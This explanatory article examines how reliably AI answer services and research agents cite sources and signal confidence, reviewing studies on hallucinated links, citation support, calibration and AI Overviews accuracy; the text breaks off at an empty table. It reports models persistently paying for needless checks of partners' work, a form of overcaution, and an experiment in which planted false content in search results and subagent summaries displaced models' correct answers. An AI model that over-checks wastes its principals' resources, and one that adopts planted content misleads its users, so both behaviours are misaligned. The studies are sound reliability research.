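# How far AI agents can trust answers from other AI services

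## What changes when an agent asks an AI service instead of opening the source?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide, step by step, how to carry out a task. Many tasks depend on facts the model lacks, and agents increasingly get those facts by asking another AI system, which searches and reads out of the agent's view and returns a written answer. Such systems now look things up routinely. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that web search became more common over time on all four platforms.

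A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. The facts it can state without looking anything up come from that training, which stops at some date. If asked about last quarter's results, it has no data to answer from, but it may still give a plausible figure. A statement that neither the model's sources nor the facts support is usually called a hallucination.

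Tools are the standard remedy. In a tool call, the large language model (LLM) writes a structured request, such as the name of a search function and a query. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent repeats this until the task is done. Anthropic, which makes Claude, defined agents in 2025 as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", a definition the programmer Simon Willison quotes with approval on his blog. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents first and the model writes its answer from them. A deep research system extends this to many searches and produces a long report with citations.

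Agents can also divide work among themselves, with an orchestrator that splits a task into parts, hands each part to a subagent, and assembles the results. Anthropic tells developers that the orchestrator receives only a subagent's final message, not its intermediate tool calls or their results. The company lists this as a benefit because a research subagent can go through dozens of files without filling up the limited amount of text the orchestrator can hold. But it also means the orchestrator, like a program that pays an outside company for answers, is relying on an answer service. An answer service is an AI system that another program queries and that returns a written answer, with or without citations, instead of the documents.

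### Three routes to a fact

An agent looking for a company's annual revenue can open the company's annual report, which is the primary source (the document that first recorded the fact). The report shows the number with the fiscal year, the currency, the previous year's figure, and any relevant footnotes, such as one about a division sold in March. Reading it takes time and can mean processing hundreds of pages. The report also gives only the company's own account, so the agent won't see whether anyone disputes it.

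However, an agent that "opens" a page may see only a summary of it. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) describes a web agent whose "visit" tool returns a summary of the page. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) prints the instructions for such a summary. A model receives the page and the agent's current goal, and is told to ignore "unrelated or tangential content" and return a summary with excerpts that are either verbatim or "minimally edited". A footnote about restated accounts could easily count as tangential. An agent that uses a tool like this is asking an answer service about the page, even if its log records a visit.

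Search results take less work to read than the full sources. TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, which is written for programmers, describes a typical set as giving a title, an address and a snippet for each page, plus publication and last-updated dates where these exist. The agent sees several sources side by side, so it can see the conflict if one snippet gives $4.2 billion and another $3.9 billion. But the results can lack context, because a snippet may include the number and cut off before the year, and the dates are optional.

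An answer service reads the search results and returns one text, which leaves out most of what it retrieved. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 pages per user prompt on average, and Amani and colleagues found that its answers cited 13.3% of them. The rate ranged from 1.8% for Grok to 34.1% for DeepSeek. Many of the uncited pages were presumably duplicates or junk, but for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited pages from the search supported between 14% and 53% of the claims in the answers. A program that receives only the answer and its links cannot determine whether an uncited page repeated a figure in the answer, contradicted it or supplied it.

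The service's uncertainty can also be lost. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the form of the handoff and call the result "confidence laundering". Before a model commits to an answer, its internal state may spread probability over several candidates, but the interface transmits only the top one. A near-tie between $4.2 billion and $3.9 billion therefore produces the same sentence as near-certainty, which makes the answer look more reliable than the process that produced it. The receiving agent may later notice that the evidence looks thin, but it has to make a new estimate without the information the service had when it answered.

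Shi and colleagues think a confidence score would only partly solve the problem, because one number cannot show whether the uncertainty comes from a weak page, an ambiguous question or conflicting sources, and each calls for a different response. They propose passing along some of the model's internal state instead. In their experiments, models that received an uncertainty signal with the upstream result were less overconfident than models that received the result alone. They somewhat overstate how much information has to be lost in the handoff, since a service can write "two sources disagree, and the lower figure may be the later one" in ordinary prose. They object that such verbal accounts depend on phrasing and may not match the actual probabilities. Even so, the loss depends partly on what the service's developers ask it to write.

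Some of the opacity is deliberate. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents from different makers, assumes the other agent is opaque. The caller gets a description of the agent and the state of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

### A revenue figure with a working link

Suppose an agent is comparing companies and asks an answer service for one firm's 2025 revenue. The reply is "$4.2 billion", with a link. The link works. It leads to a page on the firm's own website, where $4.2 billion appears as the revenue for 2024. (The firm and its figures are invented.)

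Four separate questions arise about this reply:

- Is the figure right?
- Does the page support it?
- Who produced it, and from what?
- How sure should the agent be?

Only the firm's 2025 accounts can show whether the figure is right. The service may have been right by luck, if revenue was $4.2 billion two years in a row.

The page does not support the figure, because its claim is about a different year. Citation faithfulness means whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. A crude check would pass this citation because the address is live, the company is the right one, and "$4.2 billion" appears on the page.

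The origin of the figure is harder to establish. The service's model may have read the 2024 page and mistaken the year. It may have taken the number from a news story and attached the company's page afterwards, which is quite believable given the uncited support in the donated conversations. Or the number may have come from training, with no page behind it. The reply looks identical in each case. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, builds its framework on this difference between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influenced it. In the survey's words, a tool output "can influence a decision without justifying it". The survey also points out that a correct final answer does not reveal which evidence supported its claims, so a high score on an accuracy test does not show where an answer came from. Provenance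 is the record of which model wrote an answer, what it read and which passage supports which claim. It would show the figure's origin, provided that somebody kept the record and nobody could alter it unnoticed.

How sure the agent should be depends on all of this, and on whatever the service sends along with its text.

### What the services send back

The providers' developer documentation is fairly specific on this question. The table draws on OpenAI's *Web search*, Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* and *Research Basis* from Parallel, a company that sells web research for other programs to use.

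| Provider | Link | Passage from the cited web page | Date of the page | Confidence value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Address, title and location | None | None | None |
| Anthropic | Address and title | Up to 150 characters | When the site was last updated | None |
| Google Cloud | Address, title and domain, tied to a segment of the answer | None | None | A field exists, but is empty from Gemini 2.5 on |
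| Parallel | Address | Excerpts | None | High, medium or low for each item |

A calling program can request more information than the table shows. OpenAI will list every address the model consulted, often more than it cited, and reports whether the model searched, opened a page or looked for something within one. Anthropic also returns the search results but encrypts the page content, so the caller cannot read it but can send it back for the model to use in a later turn. Developers can also leave some of the raw results out of the response for workflows that do not need them.

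In the revenue example, the passage matters most because it can show which year the figure is for. One of Parallel's examples gives Microsoft's revenue as $211.9 billion, with two excerpts that both contain the words "fiscal year 2023". An agent could use those excerpts to catch a wrong year without opening the source. A 150-character passage might cut off just before the year. If the service returns only an address and a title, the agent has to open the page or trust the service's answer.

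None of the four providers documents a confidence value that gives the probability that an answer is right. Google Cloud's scores, from 0 to 1, rate how well a reference supports a claim. In the revenue example, such a score should be low, and it would be low even if the figure were correct. Parallel bases its ratings on the strength, authority and consistency of the evidence, so "high" means consistent information from several authoritative sources. In the Microsoft example, both sources come from Microsoft, one an earnings release and the other a filing with the US securities regulator.

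### When ninety percent means seventy

When a service gives a probability, whether or not the caller asked for one, the number is useful only if it matches how often the service is right. This match is called calibration. If a service is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right.

Suppose a service gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and seven are right. The calibration gap is the difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, here 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. When a service states many different confidence levels, evaluators usually group its answers into confidence ranges, calculate the gap in each range, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its range. This average is called the expected calibration error.

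The Brier score works answer by answer. It takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the difference, and averages over all the answers. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Each of the seven right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

A service that answered "50%" every time would also score exactly 0.25, so by this measure the confident service has given its caller no useful information. If the confident service had stated 70% throughout, its calibration gap would vanish, but its Brier score would fall only to 0.21. The remaining 0.21 comes from giving right and wrong answers the same number. It shrinks only if the service states less confidence on the answers that turn out wrong, which is what a caller most needs when deciding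 whether to check. A service with no calibration gap can therefore still be of little help in deciding whether to check the revenue figure.

Ten answers are also a small sample. A service with a true accuracy of 90% will get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time by chance. Nobody can calculate a gap or Brier score for a rating such as "high" until they count how often the "high" answers are right.

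### Relying on an answer to the right degree

An agent can respond badly to an answer even when the service is perfectly calibrated. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) defines calibrated reliance as choosing the action, such as delegating, verifying or taking over the work, with the lowest expected total cost given what the agent knows about its partner. Trust in the partner is only one input to that choice. If the $4.2 billion revenue figure is going into a loan agreement, checking it may be worthwhile even when the service is nearly always right. A check will probably change nothing if the agent only needs to know whether revenue exceeded $1 billion, even if the service is unreliable.

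An agent can miss this standard by relying too much or by checking too much. Both failures predate language models. Chu and Huang credit research on automation, which had long treated excessive reliance on a machine and disuse of it as hazards.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the first failure in 14 models. In one task, an agent had to summarise three named documents and could call a subagent for each, which returned a five-sentence summary without the source text. The experimenters replaced one headline claim with a false one. In the summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer design behind today's language models, they described the design as using convolution instead of attention. On average, the false claim reached the agent's final answer 40.1% of the time. When they planted plausible wrong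 answers in web search results, the figure was 68.0%. Because a model can reasonably rely on a tool for what it doesn't know, they also looked only at items that the model got right without a tool. On those items, the planted content still displaced the correct answer in 26.8% of cases with the subagent and 56.4% with search.

Chu and Huang wrote scenarios whose instructions state how reliable each partner is and what each action costs, so the cheapest choice can be calculated. In 32 of them, testing a partner's work cost more than it could be expected to save. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test in 29 of those 32. Five of the other six models also persistently chose needless tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the exception.

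Claude Sonnet 5 appears in both studies. In a smaller run of the search experiment, it and three other frontier models each adopted the planted false answer about half the time when the search results carried no warning. In the other study, it overpaid for checks when it was given the odds and prices. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but simply telling the model to be more suspicious would help in the search experiment and worsen the overpaying in the other study.

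## How often do the cited sources support the answer?

How much checking an agent should do depends partly on how often the citations it receives hold up. Researchers test this in four ways, and the results differ so much that a percentage means little until one knows which test produced it. For the invented revenue answer, "$4.2 billion" with a link, the tests would ask:

- whether the link leads to an existing page
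- whether the page is about the right subject, here the firm's revenue
- whether the page supports the claim, which requires $4.2 billion for 2025 and not for 2024
- whether every claim in the answer that needs a source has a citation that supports it

An answer can pass any of these four tests and fail the next. Search engines match pages by subject, so a service can easily find a page about the right firm, but that page will also contain many figures for other years and divisions. A service that writes ten factual sentences and cites only one of them, correctly, has a citation faithfulness of 100%, but its citation recall, the share of claims needing a source that the cited sources support, is 10%. None of the tests shows that a claim is true, because the cited page may be wrong.

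### Links to pages that may never have existed

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. They classed a dead address as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had a copy, and as hallucinated if it didn't. By this definition, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were hallucinated, depending on the system, and 5.4% to 18.5% were either stale or hallucinated.

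The highest rates came from Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which cited about 113 web addresses per question. Rao and colleagues pooled it with OpenAI's deep research agent and found that 10.7% of the addresses were fabricated, compared with 4.8% for models that search only once. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the pooled addresses. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%, a lower rate than that of six of the eight single-search models, so the high pooled rate is mostly due to Gemini.

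The archive test can also count an obscure real page as invented. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this, yet they still describe their rates as lower bounds. The donated conversations suggest that this error is common. When Amani and colleagues applied a similar test to them, 2.0% of the ChatGPT citations that came from search results counted as hallucinated, compared with only 1.0% of those that matched no search result and presumably came from the model's training. A search engine can hardly return a page that never existed, so many of the "hallucinated" links from search results were probably real pages that disappeared before anyone archived them.

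Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which checks an address and consults the archive, and let them correct their citations before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were hallucinated, which conflicts with the 0.6% figure because hallucinated links are dead by definition. About a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude remained unclassified, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. The smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds.

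The tool checks only whether a page exists. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may still cite a page that doesn't support the claim, and the experiment did not measure how often this happens.

### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested each citation for existence, subject and support. Fourteen models, each working as a research agent with web search, wrote reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the page. An AI judge, a language model with grading instructions, then decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

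| Model | Questions yielding a cited report | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
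| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

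Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models, and the 11 closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored above 80% for citing pages on the right topic. Those 11 scored between 39% and 77% for citing pages that supported the sentence. With GPT-5.4, at least 46 of every 100 citations led to a page on the right topic that did not support the sentence, and an agent that only opened the link and checked the topic would have accepted all of them.

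Onweller and colleagues call the last column "factual accuracy", which is misleading. The judge failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain, so a true claim with the wrong link fails. That is the right rule for testing citations, but the column doesn't show how many claims were false.

Parts of the design probably make the support scores too low. For the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the support test, but they say both tests used the same fetched text. If the limit applied to both, any figure from page 30 of an annual report would have been marked unsupported. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which may have been the model's own commentary. The team calibrated the judge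 by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but doesn't report how often the reviewers agreed with it.

The sample also looks smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. Every percentage in the table's first column is a multiple of one thirtieth. For example, 83.3% is 25 out of 30, and no whole number out of 130 gives it. If there were about 30 questions per model, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports, and a difference of a few points between neighbouring models is not meaningful. The gap between the topic and support scores is too wide and too consistent to be due to chance, though the 5,000-character limit may explain some of it.

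### Does more searching make citations worse?

To test whether agents cite better when they search more, Onweller and colleagues capped two models at seven different numbers of tool calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: page supports claim | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
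| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The "42%" drop that Onweller and colleagues quote is the average of those two drops, in percentage points. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its initial score and Claude lost 28%. Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. The team attributes the drop in support to overload, saying that as the number of sources grows, the model attributes facts to the wrong ones or runs them together.

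The percentages may rest on very few claims. Onweller and colleagues do not give the counts, but 11 claims out of 14 would produce 78.6%, and all three of Claude's scores at ten calls fit a sample of 39. If both ends of the Claude curve rest on about 40 claims, the difference between them has a standard error of about 10 points, so a fall of 22 points is barely more than chance would explain. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to dismiss as chance, but its results are not very consistent. In the main comparison, where the closed models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7% for support, which is higher than at any cap from 10 calls up.

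The experiment also cannot separate the effect of extra searching from the effect of writing a longer, more detailed report. Two searches probably lead to a short report with a few general claims, and 150 to a long one full of specific numbers, which are harder to support. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet, so the safest reading is that extra searching did not improve these two models' citations and may have made their citations much worse.

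If the effect is real, one possible cause is that an agent with many sources reads less of each. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) varied how much of each source a small open model, running on a laptop, saw when writing cited briefs on 63 research questions. As the extracts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45% to 58%, with most of the gain by 800 characters. When a second automatic judge scored the claims, the rise was similar, from 44% to 61%. Frontier agents can read far more than 1,500 characters of a page, so the result may not carry over to them.

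### Faithful citations and missing sources

Chaganti built each question from a published paper and treated that paper's reference list as the sources a good brief should cite. This tests whether the right sources are present, which most citation tests ignore. The model cited about 40% of the listed sources, however much of each source it saw, because its search step had found only 43% of them. Chaganti multiplies the share cited by the share of claims that were supported, and calls the product trustworthy coverage. It rose only from 0.18 to 0.22 as the model was shown longer extracts.

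In another run, Chaganti gave the model the right papers directly. The model then cited 60% of them, but its sources still supported only 58% of its cited claims, the same share as when it used the wrong papers. An agent could therefore check every citation in a brief built on the wrong papers without learning what was missing.

Improving faithfulness can reduce coverage. Chaganti tried removing, rewriting or adding new citations to weakly supported claims in short briefs. Each method raised faithfulness from 44% to between 66% and 69%, but cut the share of relevant papers cited from 39% to 30% or less.

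*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the sources listed by commercial services supported their answers. For each answer, it used two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One marked which sources each statement cited, and the other marked which sources supported it, according to an AI judge. In the paper's worked example, four of the seven citations are correct, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The second grid shows ten places where a source supports a statement, and the answer cited four of them, so its "citation thoroughness" is 4/10. Thoroughness is stricter than citation recall because it penalises an answer for leaving out a second source that supports the same statement. The paper also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

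Researchers put 303 questions to nine services in August 2025. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79% of citations accurate and 12.5% of relevant statements unsupported. In the same model's ordinary web search mode, 31% of citations were accurate and 59% of relevant statements were unsupported, so citation quality evidently depended as much on the service as on the model. The other research agents had citation accuracy between 50% and 72%, but between 54% and 97.5% of their relevant statements were unsupported.

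Some of these numbers are hard to believe. The audit found no supporting source for 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research agent, yet it rated 58% of the agent's citations as accurate. The agent's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, so three or four citations per report should have been accurate. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, or if the reports were very uneven. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in their table and 40.3% in their text. Their judge's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with those of human annotators, at 0.62. The audit is good evidence that services differed widely, but weaker evidence for any single rate.

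Amani and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting with the claims in an answer and looking for support in anything the service had found. Between 30% and 46% of claims were supported by the citation attached to them. Others were supported by a link elsewhere in the answer or, as the previous section described, by a search result that the answer never cited. The researchers found no support anywhere for at least 15% to 20% of claims. They used a different judge model for each platform and checked the verdicts against human ones on only 30 examples, so a difference between ChatGPT and Claude could come from the judges.

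If an agent opens the link attached to a claim and doesn't find the claim there, the citation is bad, but the service may still have read another page that supports it. The agent can quickly check the other links in the answer before discarding the claim.

### Google's AI Overviews: one in nine, or about half

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Three teams have tested the citations in these summaries since late 2025, and their results were very different.

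Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 single-fact claims and compared each with the full text of every page the overview cited. It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a page, and 1.4% were on points where the pages disagreed with each other. Human annotators confirmed 98 of 100 sampled verdicts.

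The true rate of unsupported claims may be even lower, because Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather figures also counted as errors only because the page had changed before the crawler reached it.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026 and found much weaker support. Their classifier, a small model trained to compare statements with documents, judged that the sources supported 47.1% of the cited statements. A hand check of 100 statements showed that the classifier was too strict, so they corrected the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no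 citation. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, and this share was highest for the riskiest questions, at 17.6%.

Oumi, the company that makes the classifier, ran its own test of Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 37% of the correct answers written by Gemini 2 linked to pages that did not fully support them, compared with 56% of those written by Gemini 3.

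Most of the gap between the low scores that Agnoli and colleagues found and the higher ones that Xu and colleagues found probably comes from how the two teams counted and judged. Health as a subject doesn't explain the gap, because it was Xu and colleagues' highest-scoring category, with 94.8% of claims supported, although it contained only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, at 44 words on average, and that the judges differed. But difficulty made little difference within their own data, where support was 52.2% for the least complex questions and 46.3% for the most complex.

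### Why the rates differ so much

The table gives the share of supported items from each study, with what it counted and where it looked for support.

| Study | Unit counted | Where support could come from | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Single fact | Any page the overview cites | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statement | Pages cited for it | 47%, or 57% corrected |
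| The Decoder, on Oumi's test with Gemini 3 | Whole correct answer | Linked pages | 44% |
| Onweller and colleagues, closed models | Cited sentence | Page cited for it | 39–77% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, GPT-5 in two modes | Single citation | The cited page | 31% and 79% |
| Amani and colleagues | Single fact | The attached citation | 30–46% |
| Chaganti, longest extracts | Cited claim | Source cited for it | 58% |

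A support score can be good when measured per claim and bad when measured per answer. In the overviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 89% of claims had support, but only 42% of overviews had support for every claim. The other 58% contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's 56%. Overviews averaged about 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 22% of overviews (0.89¹³) would have support for every claim. The actual share is higher because unsupported claims cluster in particular overviews.

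The measured support rate also depends on which pages a judge may consult. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page an overview cited, so a fact could pass even if the link beside it was wrong. Agnoli and colleagues required support from the pages cited for that particular statement, and a statement can contain several facts. An agent that opens the link next to a claim should expect a success rate closer to the one Agnoli and colleagues found than to 89%.

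Some judges are stricter than others, even when everything else is the same. On the 100 statements that Agnoli and colleagues checked by hand, people found 67% supported, while the classifier found 54%. Chaganti's judge gave each claim a probability of support, with 0.5 as the threshold for counting it as supported. The best score on retrieved sources was 58%, but it would have been 67% with a threshold of 0.3 and 49% with a threshold of 0.7.

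The type of question also has some effect. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, half of them about sport. Such searches often have short factual answers that many pages repeat. The research questions in the other tests require combining sources, so a model has more chances to cite the wrong source for a fact.

The effect of a model's release date is the hardest to judge. In an early, much-quoted test in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that AI search tools misidentified the sources of most of the news excerpts it gave them, but those tools are now outdated. There is surprisingly little evidence that newer models cite better. Oumi's results were worse for Gemini 3 than for Gemini 2. In the comparison by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above its predecessor, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 below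 GPT-5.2. The comparison used perhaps 30 questions per model, so some of those declines may be noise. Even so, an agent shouldn't assume that a service's citations improved because its provider upgraded the model.

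## How accurate are retrieval-augmented answers, and does confidence track accuracy?

Citation tests don't show whether an answer is true. In the revenue example, the service may have correctly copied $4.2 billion from a news story whose author misread the accounts. An agent that only checks citations would accept that false figure. It would also reject a true figure linked to the wrong year's page.

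### Truth and support in the same answers

*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that scored the same Google AI Overviews for both accuracy and support, which shows how often the two differ. Oumi entered questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's public set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with short known answers. GPT-5 compared each overview with the known answer, and Oumi's classifier compared every sentence with the passages that Google had linked. Of 1,609 overviews that Gemini 3 wrote in early 2026, 91% gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and supported on every claim.

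Webb also breaks the overviews down into 4,876 individual claims. The table gives each group as a share of all claims.

| | Cited passages support the claim | Cited passages do not support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overview answered the question correctly | 63% | 29% |
| Overview answered the question wrongly | 4% | 4% |

An agent learns little about whether one of these overviews answered the question correctly by checking a randomly chosen claim against its cited passage. Before the check, the chance that the answer is correct is 92%. It rises to 94% (63/67) if the passage supports the claim and falls to 88% (29/33) if it doesn't. The cited passages supported about half of the claims in the wrong overviews, presumably because an overview can give the wrong date for an event and still describe the event correctly. Checking the one sentence that answers the question would probably reveal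 more, but Webb gives no separate figures for those sentences.

### Nine in ten, for short factual questions

The 91% covers only the answer to the question. Nobody checked whether the other facts in the overviews were true. Oumi also kept only overviews whose links all led to specific passages that its program could find. The Decoder reports 4,326 searches, so roughly 37% produced an overview that Oumi could score. The rest may have been more or less accurate.

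The Decoder also reports Google's view that the study has "serious holes". According to Webb, a spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. If some are wrong, Oumi will have marked some correct overviews as errors, so the true accuracy may be above 91%. Webb replies that on SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set that Google checked and prefers, Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because three points would be a third of the errors Oumi counted.

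Accuracy seems to have improved between model versions. On 158 questions that yielded usable overviews in both rounds of the test, Gemini 2 was right on 89% in late 2025 and Gemini 3 on 94% a few months later, but this difference of about eight questions could be chance. On the same questions, the share of overviews that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, which is less likely to be chance. The Decoder's figures for correct answers without full support, 37% and 56%, match this small comparison when calculated as shares of all overviews. The equivalent shares of correct overviews are 42% and 60%.

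Search quality can matter more than the model. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on SimpleQA Verified. All three had been trained to use a search tool, and they searched either a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or the live web through a commercial search service.

| Model | Accuracy with the 2018 Wikipedia copy | Accuracy with live web search |
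| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 34.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 40.7% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 85.3% |

With live search, a model small enough to run on a laptop came within six points of the Gemini 3 overviews, although on a somewhat different set of questions. Some of the gain may be spurious, because the questions are public and a live search can find pages that reprint them with their answers. That would inflate Oumi's 91% too. Still, the scores probably depend as much on how easily a search engine finds a short, settled fact as on the models.

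### News answers

News is harder because an article that was right last month can be wrong today. The main study of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed over 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

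The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. That figure includes many faults that don't make an answer false, though people often quote it as an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of answers, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. That 20% is the closest match to the 9% of wrong answers in Oumi's test, but the comparison is still imperfect because the journalists assessed whole answers while Oumi scored a single fact in each.

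Gemini also pulls the averages up, with a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers and a significant sourcing issue in 72%. The other three assistants were each below 25% for sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, those three averaged about 35% for significant issues of any kind and 17% for sourcing.

The assistants tested were already improving, and the models they ran on are now more than a year old, so without newer results the 45% is a poor guide to how today's assistants handle news. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the joint study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW's page on the project, says the EBU and its members were looking for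 ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### What models do when they don't know

When a search finds nothing useful, a model can admit that it doesn't know or it can guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure models' tendency to guess. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer any of them.

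The company calls its measure the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that answers 95 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other five has a hallucination rate of 100%, though it is wrong only 5% of the time.

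In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

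A caller needs a different number, the share of the answers it receives that are wrong. This can be calculated for three of the models using the net score that the company also publishes, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and gives wrong answers to half of the questions it doesn't get right, so if it answers *x*% correctly, then *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*) = 48, and *x* is about 65. The table gives rounded results per 100 questions.

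| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
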